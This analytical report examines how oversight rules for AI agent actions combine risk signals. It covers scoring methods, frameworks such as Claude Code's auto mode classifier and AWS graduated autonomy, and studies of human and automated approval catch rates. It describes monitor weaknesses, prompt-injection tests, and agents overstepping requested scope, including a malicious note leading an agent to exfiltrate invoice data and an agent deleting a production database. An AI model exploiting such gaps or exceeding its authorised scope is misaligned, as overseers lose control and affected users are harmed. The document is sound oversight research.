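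Some sensible rules cannot be expressed by adding weights and comparing the total with a threshold. Suppose an action needs approval if an error is both likely and serious, or if the action is both irreversible and open to outside influence, but no other pair of warnings is enough. The weights of "likely" and "serious" must reach the threshold, and so must those of "irreversible" and "open to influence", so all four add up to at least twice the threshold. But "likely" and "irreversible" must stay below it, and so must "serious" and "open to influence", so the same total must also be less than twice the threshold, which is impossible. Ersek Uyanık uses the same pattern to show the limits of MR-Sort, and the more general model in the thesis replaces the weights with a list of sufficient combinations.

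### The Sugeno integral

The Sugeno integral combines ordinal ratings using only minimums and maximums:

S(s) = max over all sets T of signals of min( μ(T), lowest sᵢ in T ).

μ(T) is the highest level that the signals in T can justify on their own, and adding a signal to T must not lower it. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) describes the integral as a counterpart of expected utility in which a maximum replaces the sum and a minimum replaces the product. Marichal notes that the result is always one of the ratings or one of the μ values, so the method never averages "low" and "high" into "medium".

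A designer might set μ to 1 for each single signal, 2 for loss and irreversibility together, 1 for the other two pairs and 3 for all three signals. The deletion then gets level 2, or level 1 after a trial restore. The payment gets level 2 and the ticket gets level 1. These results are reasonable, but an action with a tested undo and more than a 10% chance of losing over 100,000 dollars (3, 3, 0) also gets level 1, which seems too low.

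Raising μ to 2 for the pair of error and loss puts the riskier action at level 2, but it also puts the deletion back at level 2 after the trial restore. Converting each signal separately before combining them can fix this. *Axiomatizations and factorizations of Sugeno utility functions* (2011) studies this kind of function for criteria without a common scale. If a 1–10% chance of error counts as 1 instead of 2, the tested deletion returns to level 1 and the riskier action stays at level 2. Each such change is easy to explain, but it takes several of them to match what the sum of grades did without adjustment.

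### SSVC

SSVC, short for Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, shows how a monotone table works in practice. Each input has a few ordered values, CERT/CC recommends two to five, and the outcomes are ordered too, for example from "defer" to "immediate". The version from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2022), has four inputs:

- Exploitation is "none", "public proof of concept" or "active".
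- Automatable is "no" or "yes", depending on whether attackers could reliably automate an attack.
- Technical impact is "partial" or "total" control over the software.
- Mission and well-being is "low", "medium" or "high".

The table's 36 rows lead to Track, Track*, Attend or Act. Half lead to Track and four lead to Act. In the 84 pairs of rows that differ by one level in a single signal, the outcome never becomes less urgent as that signal rises.

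SSVC also combines two kinds of rule, a maximum and a table. The mission and well-being rating is the maximum of two ratings, one for the organization's essential functions and one for harm to the public. CERT/CC's *Version 2024.3 Changelog* (2024) gives the reasoning for a similar combination: if a person is going to die or the organization is going to fail, either is reason enough to act, even if the other rating is low. Low system exposure, however, may offset a high impact, so the table handles that trade-off row by row. An AI company could likewise take the maximum of its ratings for financial loss and harm to customers, then use a table to combine the result with reversibility.

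No weighted sum could reproduce CISA's table, as four of its rows show:

| Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact | Mission and well-being | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Total | High | Track* |
| None | Yes | Partial | High | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | No | Total | Medium | Track* |
| Public proof of concept | Yes | Partial | Medium | Track |

In the first two rows, an automatable attack with partial impact is more urgent than a non-automatable one with total impact. In the last two rows, it is less urgent. A sum that gives each value fixed points would have to rank the two the same way in both cases. Monotonicity allows the switch because the two combinations are incomparable. CISA may have had a good reason for it, but it could also be an accident, so designers should look for such switches and ask the experts whether they intended them.

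CERT/CC has a program that drafts such tables, described in its *SSVC Policy Generator Tool*. The program lists all the combinations in a sequence where none comes before one that it dominates. It then assigns the outcomes in order along the sequence, giving each an equal share of the rows unless the user sets other shares, so the draft is always monotone.

Many of the draft's trade-offs are arbitrary, though. With two three-valued inputs and four outcomes, the program assigns the lowest outcome to the safest of the nine combinations and to either (low, medium) or (medium, low), whichever comes first in the sequence. It therefore ranks one of these two as more dangerous than the other without any evidence. Its optional check of the order is off by default and applies only to its own draft, so experts who change the table have to check it again. In the 2024 changelog, CERT/CC called the program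 a prototype that was "not ready for prime-time yet".

CISA's inputs have no value for "unknown". Analysts instead make the most reasonable assumption based on earlier events, and CISA notes that this requires reliable historical evidence. A company with a new agent has little such evidence, so it would do better to include "unknown" as a value.

### Signals whose direction changes

Monotone rules rely on the assumption that a higher value of a signal never means less danger. Some signals break this assumption. Repeating a call is dangerous for a payment but harmless for a deletion, so a rule that uses the signal "repeated call" would need to raise the oversight level only for the payment, and might reasonably lower it for the deletion. Payment size is another example, since an amount far below the normal range can be as suspicious as one far above it.

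If a signal's direction varies between tools, the usual remedy is to redefine the signal. "Harm if the call runs twice" has the same direction for every tool, and so does "distance from the normal amount". A separate table for each type of tool also works. If nobody knows the direction in advance, it can sometimes be learned from examples. *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data* (2021) covers this case for majority-rule sorting. But a signal whose direction nobody can explain is probably not ready to be used for oversight.

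Urgency is harder to handle because it raises the stakes and also makes waiting more harmful. A rule that treated it as another reason to require approval would do so when waiting for approval does the most harm. Suppose an agent detects fraudulent orders and proposes to take a web shop offline. If there is a 2% chance that the agent is wrong, and a mistaken shutdown costs $50,000, the expected loss from a mistake is $1,000. A reviewer who stops 80% of mistaken shutdowns would save $800 on average. If the fraud costs $100 a minute, asking for approval is worthwhile only if the answer comes within about eight minutes. At $1,000 a minute, the answer has to come in less than a minute.

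Urgency is better split into two signals. The amount at stake belongs in severity and raises the level of oversight. The harm from delay is a separate signal that lowers it. The rule is still monotone if the designer enters this second signal in reverse, as the time available for a decision. The signal should come from a source that neither the agent nor outsiders can influence, because a scammer would also claim that a request is urgent. A smaller action can often avoid the choice between delay and less oversight. For example, the agent could hold new orders for ten minutes, which is easy to undo, while someone looks at the evidence.

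### Rules learned from data

A company with a long record of approvals and errors could let software learn the combination rule, but without a constraint the learned rule can be absurd. Suppose the record contains 900 small payments with 18 errors, and 100 large payments with no errors because an employee carefully checked each large payment. A program trained on this record will rate large payments as safer and assign them less oversight.

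A monotone constraint rules out that conclusion, but it does not correct the data. The least-squares monotone fit to this record gives both groups the same error rate, 18 in 1,000 or 1.8%. Large payments would no longer look safer than small ones, but the estimate is still little help in predicting how often they would go wrong if nobody checked them. To find out, the company would need to record what the agent proposed before the employee corrected it.

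Some of the ordinal methods are monotone by design. *Machine Learning with the Sugeno Integral* (2020) uses the integral to sort cases into two classes. Because μ cannot fall when a signal joins a set, no training data can produce a rule that violates the order. Ersek Uyanık describes two ways to learn MR-Sort models, an exact method that can handle up to about 100 examples and a faster approximate method for larger sets. Other researchers used the approximate method to predict the risk grade that patients receive before surgery.

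When there are few examples, many rules fit them equally well. Ersek Uyanık describes an approach that keeps all of these rules and finds which categories are possible for a new case. If reviewers have given (2, 2, 2) level 2 and (1, 2, 0) level 1, any monotone rule that agrees with them must give (2, 2, 1) either level 1 or level 2. The company can use level 2 for now and ask a reviewer to decide. For (3, 2, 2), the same examples require at least level 2.

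Past decisions can also contradict each other, for instance when reviewers approved one action and held back another that was safer on every signal. A learning program can look for the rule that violates the fewest examples, which in effect treats the violated examples as mistakes. Some of them will be, but in other cases the reviewers may have known something the signals leave out, such as whether a computer edits video or monitors a patient. If the contradictions keep involving the same tool, adding the missing signal will help more than finding a better-fitting rule.

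## How current AI frameworks and products combine signals

Current proposals for AI oversight use most of the rules described so far, including a matrix, a list of conditions, weighted sums and vetoes. Some rate each action, and others rate a whole agent or system once. The oversight they prescribe for the database deletion ranges from a review afterward to a complete handover to a person, partly because most of them leave out at least one of its three main facts: the 2% chance of error, the 50,000 dollar loss and the untested backup.

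### A matrix of influence and consequence

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses a three-by-three matrix of model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much weight the AI's output carries compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be.

If low, medium and high count as 0, 1 and 2, the sum of the two ratings determines the risk, so the matrix is monotone:

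| Sum of the ratings | Risk | Required oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Low or low-medium | The AI works under supervision, which is roughly level 1 |
| 2 or 3 | Medium or medium-high | A person approves the output first (level 2) |
| 4 | High | A "human in command", which here means that a person decides and the AI only advises (level 3) |

The agent's selection is the only basis for the deletion, so its influence is high. The consequence rating has to cover the severity, probability and detectability of an error, but Kandikatla and Radeljić give no rule for combining these three. If the company rates the consequence as medium, the risk is medium-high and an employee has to approve the deletion. The company therefore has to make the hardest judgment before it can use the matrix. Kandikatla and Radeljić are also inconsistent in their examples. They write that credit approvals typically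 need a human in the loop, but they put bank loans under a human in command in a worked scenario.

Model influence also depends on existing oversight. If an employee checks every list of inactive customers against the billing records, the agent's output is only one piece of evidence. Its influence might therefore fall to low, and the matrix would allow the deletion under supervision alone. The company could then drop the check that made the influence low. The IEC 61508 rule of ignoring the planned protection would prevent this.

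### Conditions on five criteria

The matrix does not account for urgency. Kandikatla and Radeljić even suggest human confirmation or control for collision avoidance in autonomous vehicles, where a person would rarely have time to respond. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) includes urgency in a rule for software security, along with consequence, reversibility, verifiability and exposure. An action is urgent if it has to happen before a competent person could review it. It is verifiable if there is a check independent of the model, preferably a deterministic one such as a test suite. Exposure is high if an attacker could shape the inputs or if the action changes the AI system itself.

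Ghanem sets the maximum autonomy, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to the oversight levels:

| Maximum autonomy | Nearest oversight level | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| L4: the AI acts alone | 0 | Reversible, verifiable, low consequence and low exposure |
| L3: the AI acts within preset limits, and a person can veto actions and checks a sample later | 1 | Urgent and either reversible or verifiable, or all but one of the L4 conditions hold |
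| L2: a person approves each action | 2 | Not urgent, and either irreversible or of high consequence |
| L1: the AI advises, and a person decides and acts | 3 | Not verifiable, and either high consequence or high exposure |

Some changes, such as disabling a control or widening the preset limits, always need a human decision. The accountable person in each organization chooses the cut-offs between high and low.

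With two values for each criterion, there are 32 combinations. Twenty match exactly one row, eleven match two, and one matches none. These seven show the main problems:

| Consequence | Reversible | Verifiable | Exposure | Urgent | Matching rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | No | Low | Yes | None |
| High | Yes | No | Low | Yes | L3 and L1 |
| Low | Yes | No | High | No | L1 |
| High | Yes | No | High | No | L2 and L1 |
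| High | Yes | Yes | High | No | L2 |
| High | Yes | Yes | High | Yes | L3 |
| High | No | Yes | High | Yes | L3 |

An example of the combination without a row might be a short status message that must go out within seconds and that nobody can take back. Ghanem writes elsewhere that urgent actions outside the preset limits "are simply not available to the machine". That rule would block the message, which seems harsh if the message is harmless.

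The overlaps matter more because the rule doesn't specify which row takes precedence. In the second case, L3 would let the agent act immediately, while L1 would leave the action to a person. If the more permissive row takes precedence, the rule isn't monotone, because in the third and fourth cases raising the consequence from low to high would move the action from L1 to L2. A person would then have to carry out the milder action but only approve the more dangerous one. If the stricter row takes precedence, the rule is monotone at any given urgency, as long as the missing combination gets L1, L2 or L3.

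If the stricter row wins, however, the result for a high-consequence action depends on verifiability and never on reversibility, although Ghanem calls reversibility "the single most important criterion". If the deletion counts as high consequence, with low exposure and no urgency, it gets L1, and a database administrator has to take over. A successful trial restore would not change that, but a fixed query that lists any of the 40,000 customers who have ordered in the past two years would move the deletion to L2, because it makes the selection verifiable. The query takes little effort and would be worth running under any of these rules.

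The last three cases show the effect of urgency. When consequence, reversibility, verifiability and exposure are all high, urgency alone moves the action from L2 to L3. If the stricter row takes precedence, the same happens in six of the 16 combinations of the other criteria. Ghanem argues that if nobody can review an action in time, the only choices are to let the AI act within limits or not to automate the action. This is true, but the urgency criterion measures only whether a person could answer in time. It does not measure the harm from delay, which is what would justify acting without approval.

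In the final case, the agent is allowed to take an irreversible, high-consequence action whose inputs an attacker could influence, because an independent check exists. This contradicts the definition of L3, which covers only reversible actions of bounded consequence. Requiring all urgent L3 actions to be reversible would remove the contradiction for those actions, but four more combinations would then match no row.

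Ghanem offers a useful way to measure whether a check is independent. Two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so one may miss the errors that the other makes. The measure divides the share of outputs that are wrong and pass the check by the share expected if the two models failed independently. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its selections wrong and a second model misses 10% of errors planted by someone else. If the two failed independently, 0.2% of selections would be wrong and still pass. If the actual figure is 0.8%, the ratio is 4, and the second model misses 40% of the agent's own errors.

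### The most restrictive response

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit rule for cases where several conditions apply. Each requirement produces a response, and the most restrictive one takes effect, as under the maximum rule.

The response also depends on what is wrong. If the agent's assessment is doubtful, monitoring may be enough for a reversible action, but an irreversible one goes to a person. The system refuses prohibited actions. If evidence is missing, the system asks for it, whether or not the action is reversible. A company could therefore require a recent trial restore as evidence for large deletions, and the agent would have to wait for the restore before deleting.

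Approvals also lapse when a relevant fact changes. If an employee approves the list on Friday and 300 of the customers place orders over the weekend, the agent cannot use Friday's approval on Monday. Most of the other rules set how much oversight an action needs but not how long an approval remains valid.

### Scores that include existing oversight

KYA, Quadri's governance layer, rates an agent by adding points for its powers, data and circumstances. It then multiplies the sum when certain risks occur together:

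score = min(100, points × min(2, product of the multipliers))

No multiplier can be below 1, so a combination can raise the score but never lower it. For example, an agent that has both an administrator's tool and access to financial data gets a multiplier of 1.25. Many groups of points also have caps, such as 60 for data sensitivity and 25 for delegation chain length. A score of 30 is medium, 60 is high and 85 is critical. By default, an agent with a critical score needs explicit approval.

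Multipliers can represent two risks being worse together than their separate scores added up, which a sum cannot. But here they also multiply the points for unrelated risks. The 1.25 multiplier adds 10 points to an agent that has 40 and 20 points to one that has 80, even if the second agent's extra points are for an untrusted supplier.

Quadri's main example is a bank's loan-review agent with a score of 77, but the paper describes the agent's governance in two ways. In one description, the agent has no human governance, which adds 30 points. In the other, it has a hybrid arrangement, which adds 10. The points listed in the first description total 68, and the multiplier would raise them to 85. The agent would then be rated critical rather than high, unless some unlisted credit lowers the score.

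Customers can only tighten KYA's settings, by raising a weight or lowering the threshold for "critical". Signed updates from outside can also only tighten them, so someone who stole the signing key could cause unnecessary restrictions but could not push a customer's weights below the default. The drawback is that customers cannot correct a default that is too cautious, because only the platform's administrators can lower it.

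The circularity in this score is larger than the 30 points for missing governance. Suppose the database agent gets 5 points as a base, 4 for a tool that writes, 8 for that tool requiring administrator rights, 6 for write access and 15 for personal data. With a human in the loop, it scores 38, or medium. Without one, the 30 points for missing governance bring it to 68, and a 1.3 multiplier for autonomous agents that write in production raises it to 88, or critical. Adding approvals would therefore lower the score by 50 points, enough to make them look unnecessary.

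Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use a simpler score for agents at financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

The variable I is the potential harm, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the total of the agent's tool scores, up to a maximum of 20. Each tool scores between 0.5 for reading internal data and 5 for making an irreversible change. The highest possible overall score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, the most serious, and other agents that score at least 15.2 are in Tier 2.

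Existing oversight limits the tier regardless of the potential harm. If a person approves every action, the score cannot exceed 6 + 8 = 14, so the agent is always in Tier 3. An agent with an autonomy rating of 3 can score at most 26, so it can never be in Tier 1. Oversight also affects the harm rating, because a harm rating of 10 means direct write access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. Removing the confirmation therefore raises both I and A, which the formula multiplies.

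If the database agent has a harm rating of 6, one tool for reading and one for irreversible deletion, it scores 20.2 without review and 5.8 if every action needs approval. Reclassifying the deletion as reversible after a trial restore would lower the score by only one point. The tier mainly determines how much testing an agent needs before deployment, so lowering the score for approvals is defensible if they will stay in place. But using the same tier to decide whether approvals are necessary would be circular.

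The number of tools alone can change an agent's tier, contrary to another claim by Narayanan and Nagaraj. They show only that tools cannot lift an agent out of Tier 3 if the rest of its score is close to zero. An agent with I = 5 and A = 4 scores 12 before its tools are counted. Twenty tools that only read internal data add 4 points and move it to Tier 2.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into categories instead of calculating a score. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three steps:

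1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run freely. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow permission rules.
2. Edits to files in the project folder run freely because people can review them through version control.
3. A language model, called the classifier, judges everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services. A quick first pass leans toward blocking, and only the actions that it flags get a second pass with reasoning.

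The classifier checks an action against more than 20 block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and finally against the user's request. It interprets requests narrowly, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of branches. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but excludes the agent's explanations, which might otherwise lead it to a wrong decision.

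When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If no user is available, as when Claude Code runs inside a script, the process ends instead. The record of blocks is a risk signal for the whole session, so it can move an action from level 0 to level 2.

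An explicit user request can override an ordinary block rule, but some prohibitions are absolute. For example, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. To do so, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is level 3. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans.

In the database case, the classifier would probably allow the read-only queries. It would probably block the deletion, since a request to "tidy" the database does not authorize removing 40,000 records. If the user then wrote "delete those 40,000 records", the classifier might allow it. The rule is mainly about consent, which makes sense for an agent that tends to do more than the user wanted. But the user may not know that the selection could be wrong or that nobody has tested the backup, and the rule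 does not explicitly estimate either risk.

### Autonomy earned through past behavior

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* bases an agent's permissions on a score calculated from its record. The score is a weighted average over the agent's last 50 actions, with weights of 25% for accuracy, 20% each for safety, consistency and compliance, and 15% for efficiency.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
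|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read and list |
| T2 | 41–70 | Also write, but a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, and people review flagged anomalies |
| T4 | 91–100 | Everything, with review only afterwards |

New agents start at T1. An agent must keep a high score throughout the 50 actions to be promoted, but it is demoted immediately if its safety score falls below a floor, for which AWS does not give a value. If only the average counted, an agent with 0 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 80 and qualify for T3. When agents delegate work to each other, the lowest tier in the chain applies to the delegated action.

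The agent cannot perform the deletion at T1 and needs approval for it at T2. At T3 the deletion goes ahead unless a separate filter blocks or flags it, and at T4 an employee sees it only afterwards. But the 50 actions in the record can, as described, be of any kind, so they could all be read-only queries and may show little about how the agent handles deletions. Even 50 deletions without an error would be weak evidence, because the error rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

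The tier also depends on how carefully operators reviewed the agent's earlier proposals. If they reject 30% of its proposals, its safety score cannot exceed 70. This cap lowers the average by at most 6 points, so the rejections affect the tier mainly if they push the safety score below the floor. An operator who approves everything without reading it never triggers the cap, so approval fatigue could help an unreliable agent earn more autonomy.

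### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government requires a questionnaire for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its current version dated May 2026, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A system's score as a percentage of that maximum determines its impact level. The last column gives the requirements from the April 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The 2026 questionnaire cites different section numbers, so a department should check the directive's current wording.

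| Impact level | Share of the maximum score | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | The same as Level I |
| III | 51–75% | People must be able to intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | The same as Level III |

The four levels therefore produce only two degrees of human involvement in individual decisions. The levels differ more in their other requirements. For example, a Level III system needs approval from the head of the department before it can operate, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

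Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A project that earns at least 80% of the attainable mitigation points gets a 15% deduction from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points is at 56%, or Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 80.75 points, or 48%, which is Level II. A person then no longer has to make the final decision. The same can happen with any risk score from 86 to 99. The deduction is questionable because some mitigation measures, such as consultation during design, cannot stop a wrong decision about a particular person.

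Severe impact alone also cannot raise a system's score above Level II, because all 20 questions about impact, including reversibility, are worth 52 points together, or 31% of the maximum. A system with the worst answer to all 20 and no other points is unlikely, since one with severe effects would normally score points elsewhere too, but a separate minimum level for irreversible harm would remove the problem.

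If departments don't know an answer, they should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where they get no credit, but for risk questions it counts missing information as low risk.

The Canadian rules avoid one kind of circularity, because adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from the assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system remains subject to the directive even if an officer makes the final decision.

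The assessment rates a system once, then again on a schedule or when the system changes. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a claims-processing system list 30 risk points and Level I. If the assessment covered the database agent, every query and the deletion it performs would get the same level, so the company would still need another rule for individual actions.

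### Tests of the rules

Few of these proposals include a test of the rule itself, and most of the tests that exist are small or artificial.

| Proposal | What it rates | Deletion with an untested backup | Reported test of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandikatla and Radeljić | Use of an AI system | Needs approval if the consequence is medium | None, only three illustrative scenarios |
| Ghanem | Action | A person takes over if the consequence is high and no independent check exists | None |
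| Bhadane and colleagues | Action | Waits for a trial restore if policy requires one | Replay of 42 scripted cases |
| Quadri | Agent, with separate checks on actions | Depends on existing oversight | Six agents scored with and without multipliers, and one past incident |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Agent | No separate rating | None of the tiers |
| Anthropic | Action | Probably blocked unless the user asks for it | Several, including tests on real actions |
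| AWS | Agent's record, with separate checks on actions | Depends on the tier | None |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | System | No separate rating | None |

Quadri found that multipliers moved two of the six agents into a higher category. This shows that the multipliers can affect the result, but not that the higher category was right. Quadri also reconstructed the agent that deleted a production database on the coding platform Replit in July 2025. The agent scores 91, and the default policy would have referred its first write attempt to a person. Quadri does not claim that this would have prevented the deletion. A single known incident also cannot show how many harmless agents would get the same rating. Ghanem notes that the database could be recovered from a snapshot, so a working backup limited the damage.

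Narayanan and Nagaraj simulate 17 agents to test how failures spread between connected agents and whether software can detect changes in their reasoning. They take the tiers as given.

Bhadane and colleagues compared their system with a simpler one that never rechecks an approval. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, the simpler system let 15 take effect and theirs let one. This result was almost inevitable, because they wrote both the cases and the rules, and they acknowledge that the simpler system could not have caught changes made after approval. The increase in human review is more informative, with their system sending 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person and the simpler one sending five.

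Anthropic has by far the most evidence, including a study that compared auto mode with 1,053 human testers, but some of it is of little use for judging the classifier. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Claude models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent.

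None of these tests compares a matrix, a score and a list of conditions on the same set of actions with known outcomes. A company could start such a comparison by applying several rules to the past actions in its logs and having someone examine the cases where the rules disagree. Most actions are harmless reads that any sensible rule would allow, so there should be few enough disagreements for a person to review carefully.

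## What human review achieves at each level

Every rule so far sends riskier actions to a higher oversight level, which reduces harm only if each level stops more dangerous actions than the one below it. Researchers have tested this mainly at level 2, where a person approves an action beforehand. People at this level stop about 5% to 76% of dangerous actions, depending on the study.

### Anthropic's test of approval

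In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

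The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Approval fatigue probably explains much of the decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Testers who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would account for some of the decline.

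The testers may also have been less careful than people are with their own work, because the code wasn't theirs and a deletion in a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. This could affect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker bias in three studies where experts did a task from their own field, and none in four others. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better.

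### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

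Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so this difference is weaker evidence than the experiment. People who work on production systems may prefer manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse. Users may also never have reviewed some of the harmful commands in the manual sessions, because about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance. Auto mode does not apply the broadest of these rules.

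Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The low rate for prompts doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, of whom 65% step in when the agent misunderstands the task and only 34% when it is about to run a risky command.

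Even so, a plan is probably easier to judge than a single command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line, which gives the reviewer very little information. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code the script contains to run.

Many users stop using approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A rule that assigns level 2 too often can therefore leave actions at level 0 in practice.

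Being careful in general does not seem to stop developers from approving agent actions without a close look. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code still often approve at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of other developers. The share was 70% among those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time.

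### Studies in which people do better

People catch many more unsafe requests when the prompt shows what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

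| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. For the database deletion, the prompt should therefore include the selection rule, the number of records, and the fact that nobody has tested the backup.

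In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 AI agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who were asked to approve each of the 18 actions stopped 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model allowed eight requested actions and people reviewed the other ten, stopping 53.9% of the seven. Fewer prompts did not improve decisions in this study, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

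Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were for unsafe or unrequested actions, as were 39% in Yan's. Anthropic's experiment included one such request per session, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. People probably check more carefully when they often see bad requests, so the higher catch rates may not carry over to everyday work, where dangerous actions are rare.

Sending suspicious actions to a person doesn't reliably stop them. In Yan's second group, the model picked out all seven unrequested actions, but people then approved 46% of them. Anthropic's testers likewise approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked. They might have been more careful if the classifier had warned them, but asking a person is still a weaker response than blocking the action.

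Effort, time pressure and training also affect the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. More employees will approve the deletion if refusing it means redoing the selection by hand.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts analyzing tissue samples replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched to the AI's incorrect answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

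### Automatic checks depend on the test as well

The classifier's 89% comes from clearly dangerous commands. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the company's employees wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Anthropic advises people to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

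Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that the miss rate was much higher when requests were vague. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (54%) and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions twice, the checker missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

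Across the three products in the study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier tool calls. A human reviewer who saw only the request and that output could not have known the rules either. When the researchers added a statement of scope to the request, Claude Code's checker missed 2 of the 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 2% of the permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

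The request to "tidy" the customer database is just as vague. Adding "delete only customers who have not ordered for two years" would help the agent, the classifier and the reviewer.

### Catch rates as risk reduction factors

Expressed as risk reduction factors, 1 / (1 − catch rate), the results are:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 1.05 |
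| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 1.16 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, short description | 45.0% | 1.8 |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 59.6% | 2.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, organized evidence | 75.8% | 4.1 |
| Claude Code's checker, vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 46% | 1.8 |
| Auto mode, 52 real actions | 83% | 5.9 |
| Auto mode, the testers' commands | 89% | 9.1 |
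| Claude Code's checker, scope stated (Yang and colleagues) | 92% | 12 |

Only the last row reaches a factor of 10, where SIL 1 starts. It covers 24 actions, so one more miss would lower its factor to 8. Anthropic's testers had a factor of 1.16, so their review removed about a seventh of the danger.

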